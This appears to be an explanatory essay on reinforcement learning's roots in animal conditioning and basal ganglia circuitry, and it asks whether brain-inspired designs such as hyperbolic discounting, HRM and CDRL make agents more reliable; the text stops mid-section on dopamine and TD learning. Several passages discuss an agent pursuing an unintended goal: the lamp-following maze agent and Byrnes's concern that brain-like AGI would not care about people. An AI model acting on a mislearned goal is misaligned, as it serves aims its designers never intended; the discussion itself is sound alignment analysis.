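# Do learning architectures drawn from animal learning and the basal ganglia make AI more reliable?

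## Animal learning, the basal ganglia and reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Part of the field's vocabulary comes from psychology, where researchers have trained animals with rewards and punishments for over a century. Some of its designs have counterparts in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help select actions and learn from reward. *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology* (Subramanian, Chitlangia and Baths, 2020) traces many of the field's core ideas to animal learning and neuroscience, while crediting engineers with considerable independent innovation.

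Engineers can adopt an idea borrowed from animal learning or the basal ganglia, and it can raise scores on some test, without making the system more dependable when conditions change. These three kinds of success are easy to confuse.

### Two kinds of conditioning

In Pavlovian conditioning, an animal learns that a cue predicts an outcome. In the classic demonstration, described in *Conditioned Reflexes*, Pavlov (1927) rerouted a dog's salivary duct to the outside of its face so that he could collect and count the drops of saliva. The glands stayed inactive when there was no special stimulus. When a metronome that had previously signalled food began to beat, the dog started to salivate after 9 seconds and secreted eleven drops in 45 seconds. It also turned towards the place where food usually appeared and licked its lips.

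An inborn reflex produces saliva within a second or two of food being placed in the mouth. The response to the metronome is learned and, more surprisingly, the response to the sight of food is too. Pavlov reports a colleague's experiment in which puppies raised only on milk did not salivate at the sight of bread or meat until they had eaten it several times.

In instrumental conditioning, an animal's action produces the outcome, whereas the dog's food arrives regardless of what it does. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in wooden boxes with food outside. Each box opened only if the cat made a particular movement, such as clawing a loop or pressing a lever. One cat, in a box with a loop at the front, took 160 seconds to escape on its first trial, 30 on its second, 90 on its third and 7 by its twenty-fourth. The early escapes were largely luck, since a confined cat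 claws and bites at everything it can reach. Over repeated trials, the cats stopped making the useless movements and kept making the one that opened the box.

Reinforcement learning algorithms have to solve both the prediction problem that Pavlov's dog faced and the control problem that Thorndike's cat faced. Much of their design concerns how solving one helps solve the other.

### The loop through the basal ganglia

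The basal ganglia circuit starts and ends in the frontal part of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, where several possible actions may be active at once. Cortical neurons excite neurons in the striatum, the main input structure of the basal ganglia. The output nuclei are the internal segment of the globus pallidus and the pars reticulata, a part of the substantia nigra. Their neurons fire constantly, so even at rest they inhibit the thalamus, a relay that connects back to the frontal cortex.

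Two routes lead from the striatum to that brake:

- In the direct pathway, striatal neurons inhibit the output nuclei. The output nuclei fall quiet, which frees the thalamus to excite the cortex, and the action can go ahead.
- In the indirect pathway, striatal neurons inhibit the external segment of the globus pallidus, which normally restrains the output nuclei. Without that restraint the output nuclei fire harder, the thalamus stays quiet, and the action does not start.

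*Basal ganglia*, a chapter of the online textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience*, explains how to check a route's net effect by counting the inhibitory links between striatum and thalamus, including the one each striatal neuron makes. The direct route has two, which cancel, while the indirect route has three, so its net effect is suppression.

The basal ganglia permit a movement by lifting inhibition, but the excitation that drives it comes from elsewhere. LibreTexts' *Basal Ganglia, Action Selection and Reinforcement Learning*, another textbook chapter, illustrates this with eye movements, for which the superior colliculus in the midbrain takes the place of the thalamus. Striatal neurons fire when they detect suitable conditions for a movement, for instance when it predicts reward, and the basal ganglia's output neurons pause. This pause frees the colliculus from inhibition, but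 only collicular neurons that are also receiving excitation about a planned movement burst into activity.

Dopamine neurons sit in a neighbouring part of the substantia nigra, the pars compacta, and release dopamine throughout the striatum. Dopamine excites direct-pathway neurons, which mostly carry D1 receptors, and inhibits indirect-pathway neurons, which mostly carry D2 receptors. A burst of dopamine, which typically follows a better-than-expected outcome, strengthens connections from the cortex onto the direct-pathway neurons that were just active. A dip, which typically follows a disappointing outcome, does the same for the indirect pathway. Over time the circuit becomes more likely to release actions that turned out well in a given situation and to hold back those that did not.

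LibreTexts lists five such loops, which run in parallel: one for the skeletal muscles, one for the eyes, and three for frontal areas that deal with plans, the value of outcomes and the costs of effort. If the circuit can select between movements, it might also select between plans or thoughts, and that possibility is a large part of why it attracts people who build AI systems.

### Where the standard account simplifies

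The two-pathway account has solid experimental support. LibreTexts cites a 2010 experiment in mice in which stimulating D1 neurons released movement and stimulating D2 neurons suppressed it. But the account omits some connections. A third route, the hyperdirect pathway, runs from the frontal cortex through the subthalamic nucleus to the output nuclei, bypassing the striatum. It raises the threshold for every action at once, which allows more time to choose when plans conflict. The classical diagram also shows signals moving only forward, whereas the external globus pallidus projects back to the striatum as well. Finally, the output nuclei send signals to the brainstem as well as the thalamus, and animals that have lost the entire neocortex retain surprisingly good fine motor control.

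Recordings show that the direct and indirect neurons associated with an action tend to be active together, so the picture of one pathway switched on while the other is off is also wrong. *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* interprets the two pathways as opposing each other, but an action can proceed despite strong suppression from the indirect pathway if the direct pathway promotes it more strongly.

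It is less settled whether the basal ganglia select a single action. The case for selection rests partly on Parkinson's disease, in which patients have trouble starting movements, and partly on anatomy. In each hemisphere, about 2.8 million striatal neurons converge on roughly 30,000 output neurons, which suggests a system narrowing towards one choice. Computational Cognitive Neuroscience favours a different view, in which the basal ganglia adjust many muscles at once and by degrees. Even after this narrowing, the output neurons far outnumber the roughly 600 muscles of the human body. Many studies also find that basal ganglia damage disrupts the ongoing control of a movement but not its initiation. On this view, the Parkinsonian difficulty comes from an imbalance between the pathways that causes too much suppression, not from a missing selector. That seems the better reading of the lesion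 evidence, but it makes the circuit harder to copy, because a module that picks one option from a list is much simpler to program than one that modulates hundreds of outputs together.

### A maze with numbers

RL reduces all this to a few quantities. For example, suppose an agent, the program that learns, starts in a small maze with two doors. The left door leads to a crumb worth 2 points, which ends the run. The right door leads to a corridor, then a gallery, then a piece of cheese worth 10 points, which also ends the run. In the corridor and the gallery, the agent can go on or give up, and giving up ends the run with no points.

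The agent's position is the state. Going left, going right, going on and giving up are actions. After each action the agent receives a reward, which is a single number: 2 for the crumb, 10 for the cheese and 0 otherwise. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. The value of a state or action is the total future reward the agent expects from it, usually with later rewards counting for less. That last adjustment, discounting, multiplies a reward by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay:

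$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $r_1$ is the reward for the next action, $r_2$ the reward for the one after it, and so on. The table gives the value of each sensible choice under two discount factors, assuming the agent goes on to the cheese once it enters the corridor.

| Choice | Value with γ = 0.9 | Value with γ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Start, go left | 2 | 2 |
| Start, go right | 8.1 | 1.6 |
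| Corridor, go on | 9 | 4 |
| Gallery, go on | 10 | 10 |

With $\gamma = 0.9$ the best policy is to go right. With $\gamma = 0.4$ in the same maze, the best policy is to take the crumb, because the cheese is too far away to be worth the walk.

Values also depend on the policy. If an agent chooses by coin toss at the start and goes on everywhere else, the start is worth the average of 2 and 8.1, or 5.05, when $\gamma = 0.9$. The scheme also assumes that the present state contains everything relevant to the future. If the corridor and the gallery look the same to the agent, it cannot tell from its present view whether the cheese is one step away or two, so it needs some form of memory.

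Here too, brains seem more complicated than standard RL, in which one value function estimates the expected total of a single reward signal. Subramanian and colleagues point to value-related activity in several brain areas during a single decision, and to songbird experiments that suggest separate reward signals for separate behaviours. Strobe flashes taught the birds to avoid a place but didn't change their song, while bursts of noise changed their song but not their choice of place.

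### From a table to a neural network

For the maze, the agent only has to store a table of six numbers, one for each action in each state. It could learn them by running the maze many times and averaging the discounted reward that followed each choice. Backgammon has around $10^{20}$ positions, so a table wouldn't work because almost every position the agent met would be new to it. A neural network can replace the table. It takes a description of the state, such as the pixels on a screen, and uses adjustable weights to compute values or action probabilities.

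In a table, correcting one entry leaves the others alone, but a network uses the same weights for every state, so a correction for one position shifts the estimates for many others. This allows an agent to play well in positions it has never seen when similar-looking positions deserve similar values. When they don't, learning about one position damages what the agent had learned about another. A network also returns a number for any input, however far that input lies from its training, whereas a table has an obvious gap where the agent has no experience.

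Training also becomes less stable. Many RL methods correct an estimate towards a target that the network itself partly computes, so the target changes whenever the weights change. Mathematicians have proved that such methods converge in some simpler cases, including important ones in which value is a weighted sum of fixed features. There is no general guarantee for neural networks, and the estimates can diverge.

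### What "reliable" means

An RL system can be reliable in at least four senses, and most experiments measure only one or two of them.

- Consistent training: repeated training runs that differ only in their random numbers, such as the initial weights, end with similar performance.
- Robustness: the agent retains its performance when its inputs, the dynamics of its environment or its rewards are disturbed or changed.
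- Generalisation: the agent performs well on tasks or situations that were not part of its training.
- Pursuit of the intended goal: the agent's behaviour is directed at what its designers wanted, and not at something that merely accompanied it during training.

Robustness and generalisation overlap. A newly polished floor, for example, could count as a disturbance, like static on a camera, or as a new situation, like a new building.

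A system can have some of the four without the others. Suppose ten agents learn the maze above from different initial weights, and all ten go right and reach the cheese. Training is consistent. They still go right when their view of the doors is blurred, so they are also robust to blur. When the doors are swapped, all ten still go right and collect the crumb, so they remain consistent with one another but none has generalised.

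Better training might fix that, but an agent could still learn the wrong goal. Suppose another agent learns in hundreds of different mazes, each with a lamp hanging over the cheese, and then finds the cheese in new mazes. It generalises by the usual test. If someone then hangs the lamp over an empty corner, the agent walks to the lamp without a wrong turn and ignores the cheese, because heading for the light had always led to the cheese. Its navigation still works, but it learned a different goal from the one its designer intended, and improving its navigation would not correct that.

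### Two test suites and the ablation

The Atari 2600 suite consists of several dozen old console games. The agent typically sees the screen image and receives changes in the game's score as reward. Researchers usually train and test an agent on the same game, so a high score is evidence that the agent can learn that game but little evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar situations.

ProcGen is a set of 16 games with procedurally generated levels, so researchers can train an agent on some levels and test it on others. The gap between the agent's training and test scores measures generalisation, but only to new levels of the same game.

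A score on either suite measures a whole system, which may combine a brain-inspired component with a bigger network, more training and careful tuning. To find out what one component contributed, researchers run an ablation, in which they remove or replace it, retrain the system and compare the results. If an agent scores 100 with the component and 98 without it, the component contributed little to the score, even if its design came from the brain. An ablation on ordinary Atari scores also doesn't show whether the component helps when the screen is noisy or the rules change. Researchers would have to test both versions under those conditions.

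## The argument that copying the brain makes AI reliable

Animals cope with changing conditions better than most machines do, and some researchers conclude that engineers should copy how the brain works. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) make this case in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, written after a workshop that the US National Science Foundation convened in August 2025. They argue that current AI is brittle partly because it generally stops learning once training ends. For example, a program that classifies medical images performs worse at a new hospital with different scanners and patients, and it can't correct itself, whereas a doctor improves with every patient.

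Demis Hassabis and colleagues argued in 2017 that neuroscience could suggest new algorithms and support existing ones. In 2023, Zador and colleagues proposed judging AI by whether it could match the sensory and motor skills of animals. Other advocates argue that the brain might be a useful model for safe AI because people can cooperate and they perform well in conditions far from anything they have experienced.

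The argument needs four premises:

1. Animals learn reliably in changing surroundings.
2. An identified mechanism in the brain accounts for part of that reliability.
3. The mechanism still works when engineers copy it without the rest of the animal.
4. The benefit survives in larger networks and on other tasks.

All four have to hold for the same mechanism. Even if a mechanism is well established in the brain, the argument fails if the AI copy of it doesn't work or helps on only one game.

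### Are animals reliable learners?

One objection is that animals are reliable mainly in the conditions their ancestors faced. Evolution did much of the training before the animal was born, so comparing an animal's few lessons with a neural network's entire training is misleading. People are also a poor model in many respects, since they go to war and have systematic biases.

Advocates can accept both points. They can copy particular strengths, such as robust perception, and leave out the flaws. They can also try to copy the head start. Zador and colleagues propose replacing a network's random initial weights with a structured starting point, roughly as a genome specifies a brain's initial wiring. In this narrower form the premise seems right, though the contrast with machines is now weaker in some areas. Zador and colleagues acknowledge that the best language models cope well with paraphrased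 questions and ambiguous prompts. They are mostly concerned with brittleness in machines that operate in the physical world, such as self-driving cars and robots that handle unfamiliar objects.

### Has anyone identified the mechanism?

Copying the brain can sometimes make AI more reliable. A reflex keeps the gaze steady when the head moves, and it acts in about 10 milliseconds, too fast for the cortex to take part. New glasses make the reflex's correction the wrong size. The cerebellum, which helps calibrate movement, detects the image slipping across the retina and adjusts the reflex over hours to days. The new setting then moves to the brainstem, which can apply it quickly. Researchers can identify the disturbance, the error signal and the part of the brain that responds in this case.

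Few mechanisms are understood this well. Researchers still disagree about whether the basal ganglia select single actions. Zador and colleagues say that dopamine and other chemical signals control when and how much the brain learns, but that researchers are only beginning to understand how these signals interact.

Experiments can establish what one part of the brain does, so advocates can reply that they don't need a complete account of the brain. But most such experiments concern behaviour in general. The 2010 experiment on D1 and D2 neurons, for instance, doesn't explain why a mouse copes when someone moves its food.

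### Does a part work without the animal?

Much of the case against this premise comes from Zador and colleagues, who emphasise that brains evolved together with bodies. For example, a fly's visual system fits the way the fly flies, and an owl's hearing fits the shape of its head. A circuit that depends on one body might not work in another, let alone in a program with no body.

The best counterexample is the convolutional network, a type of neural network for images. Engineers modelled it on the layered organisation of the visual cortex, and it recognises objects without a body. Steven Byrnes, who writes about the safety of brain-like AI, also argues in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that if a body or hormones turn out to matter for intelligence, he expects programmers to simulate them.

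Byrnes nonetheless thinks brain-like AI would have its own unsolved alignment problem. He argues that the cortex learns from scratch, while a reward function centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem ultimately gives rise to everything a person wants, from food to justice. Programmers who built an artificial general intelligence (AGI) on the brain's learning principles would have to write its reward function, and nobody knows how to write one that would make the system care whether people live or die. Learning alone wouldn't make it care. Byrnes notes that MuZero, a game-playing program, would produce random outputs forever if its reward were always zero.

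This objection is about whether an AI pursues the intended goal. A copy of the brain's learning machinery could work well and still pursue something its designers never wanted, like the agent that followed the lamp instead of finding the cheese. Better learning might make that failure more dangerous. Copying the innate drives too could help, but only if researchers first work out how those drives produce concern for other people. The problem is much smaller for someone adding one brain-inspired component to an Atari agent, though the component still can't fix a badly chosen reward.

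### Does the benefit last?

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern RL, gave the best-known reason for doubt in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that general methods that use growing computing power, chiefly search and learning, have repeatedly overtaken systems built on researchers' ideas about how minds work. A brain-inspired component might therefore help a small network but become useless, or even restrictive, in a large one.

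Zador and colleagues reply that scaling has never produced a new architecture. They concede that scaling may well continue to bring gains, but they expect the weaknesses they describe to persist until someone changes the design. Their reply is a forecast and doesn't specify which part of the brain to copy. But Sutton's argument doesn't rule out copying the brain. He mainly objects to built-in knowledge, such as rules for recognising a good chess position, and a learning rule taken from the brain could be the kind of general method that improves with more computation. Researchers have to test whether a given component still helps as models scale.

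### Inspiration, independent invention and resemblance

Zador and colleagues also appeal to history. They list several major advances in AI and describe each as an insight that engineers took from neuroscience. Their list includes temporal-difference learning, a way of learning predictions that matches the behaviour of dopamine neurons, yet they also write that Sutton and Andrew Barto had formalised it independently. A design can be related to biology in three ways:

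- Inspiration before the design: engineers start from a finding about animals or brains, as they did with convolutional networks.
- Independent invention: engineers and biologists reach the same idea separately, as with temporal-difference learning and dopamine on Zador and colleagues' account.
- Resemblance noticed afterwards: engineers build something that works, and someone later points out a counterpart in the brain. Experience replay, in which an agent learns again from stored experiences, is an example.

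An AI system's success can show that copying the brain helped only if its designers drew on the brain when they designed it. If engineers independently arrive at the same solution as evolution, that is still encouraging, because it suggests the solution is a good one. A resemblance noticed afterwards is weaker evidence, because almost any program will match something in the brain if the description is loose enough.

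### What would show a gain in reliability

Three things together would make a convincing case that a brain-inspired component improved reliability.

The first is a fair baseline, meaning a conventional system with the same number of parameters (adjustable weights), tuned with equal care. A baseline can be too big as well as too small. In *Benefits of Low-Cost Bio-Inspiration in the Age of Overparametrization*, Godin-Dubois, Yaman and Kononova (2026) trained controllers of many sizes for a simulated four-legged robot. On a reward for a balanced gait, larger conventional networks trained with a standard RL method did worse than smaller ones. Controllers with at most 36 parameters, modelled on the circuits that produce rhythmic movement in animals, performed about as well on that reward as the best conventional networks. A comparison with only the largest networks would have made the biological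 design look better than it was.

The second is an ablation of the brain-inspired component.

The third is a test under conditions that were absent from training, in which researchers report how far each system's performance drops. Suppose a new system wins 90% of its games normally and 70% with a noisy screen, while the baseline wins 80% and 60%. The new system is better in both conditions, but both systems drop 20 points, so by this measure the new one is no more resistant to noise.

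### Hyperbolic discounting

The agent in the maze discounted rewards by the same factor $\gamma$ for every step of delay. People, monkeys, rats and pigeons seem to follow a different curve, called hyperbolic discounting, $1/(1+kt)$, where $t$ is the delay and $k$ sets how steeply value falls. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) built an RL agent that uses this curve in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*.

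They illustrate the difference with an offer from a stranger. Many people would take \$1 million today over \$1.1 million tomorrow. If the choice is between \$1 million in 365 days and \$1.1 million in 366, many would wait the extra day. An exponential discounter never reverses its preference in this way, because each extra day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same fraction.

The reversal looks irrational, but Fedus and colleagues draw on a 1998 argument by Peter Sozou that it makes sense for an animal unsure how dangerous its surroundings are. Suppose half of all places are fairly safe, with a 90% chance of surviving each step, and half are dangerous, with a 50% chance. An animal that doesn't know where it is has a 70% chance of surviving the first step. If it survives, it is probably somewhere safe, so its chance of surviving the second step is about 76%, and the third about 81%.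 Distant steps deserve a gentler discount than near ones. If the rate of danger $\lambda$ follows an exponential distribution with mean $k$, averaging over all the possible rates gives the hyperbolic curve exactly:

$$\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{k}\,e^{-\lambda/k}\,e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda = \frac{1}{1+kt}$$

A specific reason to expect hyperbolic discounting to improve robustness is that it prepares the agent for a range of possible danger levels, whereas using a single $\gamma$ amounts to assuming one known level.

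Standard RL methods can't learn hyperbolic values directly. They move each prediction towards the reward received plus $\gamma$ times the next prediction, which requires a constant $\gamma$. Fedus and colleagues solved this by having the agent learn values for many different $\gamma$ at once and combine them in a weighted sum. With $k=1$ the weights are equal, because

$$\int_0^1 \gamma^t\,d\gamma = \frac{1}{1+t}$$

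An exact match would need infinitely many values of $\gamma$, so the agent uses a finite set as an approximation.

The first test of the method was a toy problem in which an agent chooses one of several paths. Path number $i$ is $i^2$ steps long and ends in a reward of $i$. The agent may die on the way, and the level of risk changes from run to run and is hidden from the agent. When the agent assumed the right distribution of risks, the mean squared error of its value estimates was 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best single $\gamma$ tested.

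The hyperbolic agent's error rose to 0.493 when $k$ was set to twice its true value, and to 0.814 when $k$ was set to half, which was worse than the best single $\gamma$. When the risks followed a uniform distribution instead, its error was 0.235, compared with 0.266 for the best single $\gamma$. Fedus and colleagues conclude that hyperbolic discounting is more robust to a mistaken assumption about the risks. That is clearly true when the alternative is a carelessly chosen $\gamma$, but most of the advantage disappears when $\gamma$ is chosen well. These errors also measure how accurately an agent estimates the values of all the paths, and an agent can choose well without getting every value right. With $\gamma$ tuned to 0.975, the exponential agent still picked the correct path when the risks were hyperbolic.

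They then added the method to Rainbow, a strong existing agent for Atari games, and its scores improved on 14 of 19 games. Unlike Rainbow, the new agent learned values over several time horizons and chose its actions using the hyperbolic combination of them. For the ablation, they built an agent that learned the several horizons but still chose its actions with one fixed $\gamma$. It did nearly as well, and the difference was not significant. This suggests that essentially all of the gain came from learning several horizons at once, although they did only three training runs per game.

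The likely reason is that the agent computes the values for every horizon from the same internal description of the screen, and learning the extra predictions improves that description. This is useful engineering, but it has little to do with why animals might discount hyperbolically. The agent also did worse in four of ten games when the researchers combined the extra predictions with prioritised replay, a part of Rainbow that selects the stored experiences the agent can learn most from.

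The Atari result isn't strong evidence against hyperbolic discounting, because Fedus and colleagues expected an advantage only where the risk is uncertain and the agent must choose between small near rewards and large distant ones. Atari games contain little of that uncertainty. The deep-RL experiment also didn't test the robustness claim, because the agents trained and played on the same games.

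The behavioural findings preceded the agent by decades, but the evidence from individual neurons came after it. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) cites 2025 work by Paul Masset and colleagues as suggesting that different dopamine neurons represent value over different time horizons. This resembles the part of the 2019 agent that raised its scores. But the idea of parallel horizons was already known in biology, since Zeb Kurth-Nelson and David Redish had shown in 2009 that many exponential learners voting together could reproduce hyperbolic choices.

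Samiei and colleagues used the idea more directly. Their agent keeps ten tables of values, each with its own $\gamma$, and learns how much weight to give each table in each state. They tested it on three small grid worlds in succession. In the first, the agent gathered scattered rewards and needed a horizon of 16 to 32 steps. In the third, it had to reach a large reward before the reward vanished, and a horizon of 128 steps worked best. Across ten runs, the agent scored between 36 and 40 out of 40 on every task, comparable to the scores achieved with the best single $\gamma$ for each task.

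That is closer to a test of reliability, because the task changes. But the researchers reset the agent's exploration and learning rates at each switch and chose a suitable learning rate for each task in advance, so the agent never had to detect the change by itself. On the third task, five of the runs gave the most weight to poor values of $\gamma$, though the agent still reached the large reward every time. The researchers haven't yet compared the method with other ways of adapting $\gamma$ or tried it with a neural network instead of the tables.

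### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is not based on the basal ganglia, but it is a useful comparison because an outside group analysed its components. Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, an AI laboratory in Singapore, published it in June 2025 and described it as modelled on the brain's processing at several levels and speeds. A slow module for planning and a fast module for details take turns updating a shared internal state. With only 27 million parameters, HRM scored 41% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

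ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, then ran its own tests and described them in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). On hidden puzzles, HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The 32% is impressive for such a small model, and the drop from the public result of 41% is too small to suggest that the public result was a fluke.

The two-speed design contributed little to HRM's performance. ARC Prize replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the standard architecture behind language models. The transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM, even though nobody had tuned the transformer's settings. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of the gap.

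Most of the gain came from an outer loop that feeds the model's answer back in so the model can revise it. Allowing one revision raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. The loop mattered mainly during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher even when it had only one pass to answer.

Later work supports this reading. The Tiny Recursive Model replaced HRM's two modules with a single network of about 7 million parameters, and ARC Prize reports scores of about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) also cites analyses that attribute much of HRM's gain to repeated processing rather than hierarchy. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025), a trained version of the smaller model reached 38.25% after one step and 40.5% after further steps, so most of the test-time benefit again came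 early. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes this kind of refinement loop as the central theme of the year's progress.

The loop may be brain-like too, since the brain is full of feedback connections. But engineers already had a similar loop in the Universal Transformer, and the specific claim about HRM concerned the hierarchy.

The scores are also poor evidence of generalisation. When HRM answers a puzzle, it receives a code identifying the puzzle instead of the puzzle's example pairs. It must have learned the rule for that code during training, so it can't attempt a puzzle whose code wasn't in its training data. That data included the example pairs of the evaluation puzzles, though not their answers. When ARC Prize trained HRM on those puzzles alone, leaving out 560 others, it still scored 31%. Most of its performance therefore came from learning the puzzles it would be tested on, and little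 from skills carried over from other puzzles.

### CDRL

*CDRL* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026), another comparison from outside the basal ganglia, comes closer to meeting the standard. It uses the cerebellum as the model for the part of an RL agent that estimates action values. In the brain, the cerebellum's input fibres spread out onto granule cells, which outnumber them about 27 to one. Each granule cell receives only about five inputs, and few cells are active at once. In principle, similar-looking situations then activate different sets of cells, and an error in one input reaches only a few cells.

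CDRL copies this expansion and sparseness. It also imitates the dendrites, the branching inputs of the cells that receive the granule cells' signals. The imitation keeps a slowly changing record $e_t$ of recent granule-cell activity and uses it to turn each signal $G_t$ up or down:

$$\hat{G}_t = G_t \times \bigl(1 + \alpha(e_t - 0.5)\bigr)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. This part follows fixed rules and isn't trained.

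Zhang and colleagues trained three agents on a custom version of Pong: the full model, one without the dendrites, and a conventional network. They then tested the agents with screen noise that was absent from training. The table shows the share of games each agent won at several noise levels, with one action in twenty also replaced at random.

| Screen noise | Conventional | Without dendrites | Full CDRL |
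|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.54 |

Full CDRL did slightly better than the conventional network without screen noise, and it lost less as the noise grew. Between noise levels 0 and 2, its win rate fell by 17 points, while the conventional network's fell by 39. At the highest noise level in the table, the agent without dendrites did no better than the conventional one, so the dendrites seem responsible for the advantage there. In another test, where the agent's previous action was sometimes repeated, the dendrites added almost nothing. The win rate was 91.2% for the conventional network, 97.2% for the agent without dendrites and 97.6% for full CDRL.

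The researchers also tested seven unseen game settings, with a faster ball, a slower paddle, or a paddle shortened to as little as a quarter of its length. Full CDRL won most often, followed by the version without dendrites and then the conventional network. Further tests fit the proposed explanation that sparse connections stop errors from spreading. Sparse connections made little difference when screen noise was low and helped more when it was high. They made no significant difference when the noise affected actions instead.

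This is better evidence of a gain in robustness than there is for either hyperbolic discounting or HRM, but it comes from five training runs on one simple game with an opponent that just follows the ball. Results varied widely between runs. At noise level 2, the win rates of 0.54 and 0.81 had standard deviations of 0.29 and 0.25. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tried more complex environments or continuous movements.

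The other weakness is the baseline, a conventional network with about 13 million parameters, compared with about 6 million for CDRL. CDRL's advantage therefore didn't come from size, but the conventional network may have been too large for the task. Zhang and colleagues also list a single set of training parameters for both networks, including a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, and settings that suit a sparse network may not suit a dense one twice its size. A fairer comparison would use a conventional network with 6 million parameters and its own tuned learning rate.

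## Reward prediction error and temporal-difference learning

Rainbow, the Atari agent to which Fedus and colleagues added hyperbolic discounting, learns by correcting its own predictions as it plays, as do most RL agents that estimate values. This method, called temporal-difference (TD) learning, grew out of experiments in which animals learned only when something surprised them. Years later, neuroscientists found what looked like the same calculation in dopamine neurons. This is the best-known link between RL and the brain, so TD learning is a good case for checking whether methods that resemble the brain are more reliable.

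### Blocking

In the late 1960s, the psychologist Leon Kamin taught rats that a noise came before an electric shock. He then presented the noise together with a light, again followed by a shock. When he tested the light alone, the rats showed little fear of it. Rats trained with the noise and the light together from the start feared the light much more.

Psychologists call this effect blocking, because the first cue blocks learning about the second. Both groups of rats had experienced the light and the shock together, so pairing alone can't be enough for learning. Kamin proposed that learning depends on surprise. The pretrained rats already expected a shock when they heard the noise, so the shock didn't surprise them and they learned nothing new about the light.

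In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this idea into a rule. Each cue has a value $V$, which measures how strongly it predicts the outcome. After each trial, every cue that was present changes by

$$\Delta V = \alpha\,(r - V_{\text{total}})$$

Here $r$ is the size of the reward (or shock), $V_{\text{total}}$ is the sum of the values of all the cues present, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The term in brackets is the reward prediction error, the difference between what the animal got and what it expected. The full rule lets some cues and outcomes produce faster learning than others.

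Suppose the learning rate is 0.5, the reward is 1 and the value of cue A starts at zero. On the first trial the error is 1, so A's value rises to 0.5. On the second the error is 0.5, so it rises to 0.75, and after five trials it reaches 0.969. If cue B is presented with A on the sixth trial, the error is 0.031 and B gains 0.016. Without the earlier trials with A alone, the error on the first joint trial would be 1, and B would gain 0.5.

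The rule also predicts that cues can lose value even when a reward follows them. If an animal learns about A and B separately until each has a value of 1, the two together predict a reward of 2. When they are presented together and only the usual reward of 1 arrives, the error is −1 and both cues lose value. Experimenters have observed this effect too, and call it overexpectation.

Attention, rather than surprise, could explain blocking if animals stop attending to a cue that adds no new information. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* describes two such theories, one in which animals attend to reliable predictors and one in which they attend to cues with uncertain consequences. Another objection is that the Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts the strength of an association, which nobody can observe directly, rather than behaviour. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships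 between events* argues that models descended from the rule can therefore rank behaviours but can't predict them quantitatively.

Blocking saves effort, but it could make a learner fragile. In the example above, an animal that relied on A would expect almost nothing if B appeared alone, although B had also come before a reward. Likewise, an artificial agent that follows the rule and can already predict reward from a lamp would learn little about the cheese underneath.

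### From trials to moments

The Rescorla–Wagner rule treats a trial as a single event, so it can't explain why the timing of a cue matters or how a cue can gain value by predicting another cue. TD learning extends the rule to predictions that unfold over time.

The total discounted reward from a state $s$ consists of the next reward $r$ plus $\gamma$ times the total from the following state $s'$. If the agent's values are correct, then on average

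$$V(s) = r + \gamma V(s')$$

When the two sides differ, the difference is the TD error:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

The agent adds $\alpha\delta$ to $V(s)$, which moves its estimate a fraction of the way towards the new one. If the run ends after $s$, the error becomes $r - V(s)$, the Rescorla–Wagner error for a single cue. TD learning adds the term $\gamma V(s')$, which lets a change in expectations act like a reward.

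Suppose an agent in the cheese maze always walks from the start through the corridor and the gallery to the cheese, which is worth 10. All its values begin at zero, and it updates each state's value as it leaves that state, with learning rate $\alpha = 0.5$ and discount factor $\gamma = 0.9$.

| After run | Start | Corridor | Gallery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
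| 5 | 4.05 | 7.31 | 9.69 |
| 10 | 7.66 | 8.90 | 9.99 |
| Correct value | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

On the first run, only the gallery gains value, because only the last step brings a reward. On the second run, the agent finds that the corridor leads to a gallery worth 5, so the corridor gains value even though that step brings no reward. The start first gains value on the third run.

The alternative is Monte Carlo learning, in which the agent waits until the run ends and then moves every estimate towards the total reward it received. This would have raised all three values on the first run. A TD agent can learn at every step, which matters when runs are long or never end, but its targets depend partly on its own estimates, which may be wrong.

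### Psychology first, dopamine afterwards

Sutton and Barto drew directly on conditioning research. Their 1981 model extended the Rescorla–Wagner rule to the timing of events within a trial, and in 1988 Sutton set out TD learning as a general method of prediction. The method also had an engineering precursor in Arthur Samuel's draughts program from the 1950s, which adjusted its evaluation of a position using its evaluation of later ones.

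The match with dopamine came later. Read Montague, Peter Dayan and Terrence Sejnowski published a TD model of dopamine neurons in 1996. The following year, Dayan and Montague joined Wolfram Schultz, who had recorded from the neurons in monkeys, to present the match in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*. The recordings followed the TD error at three moments:

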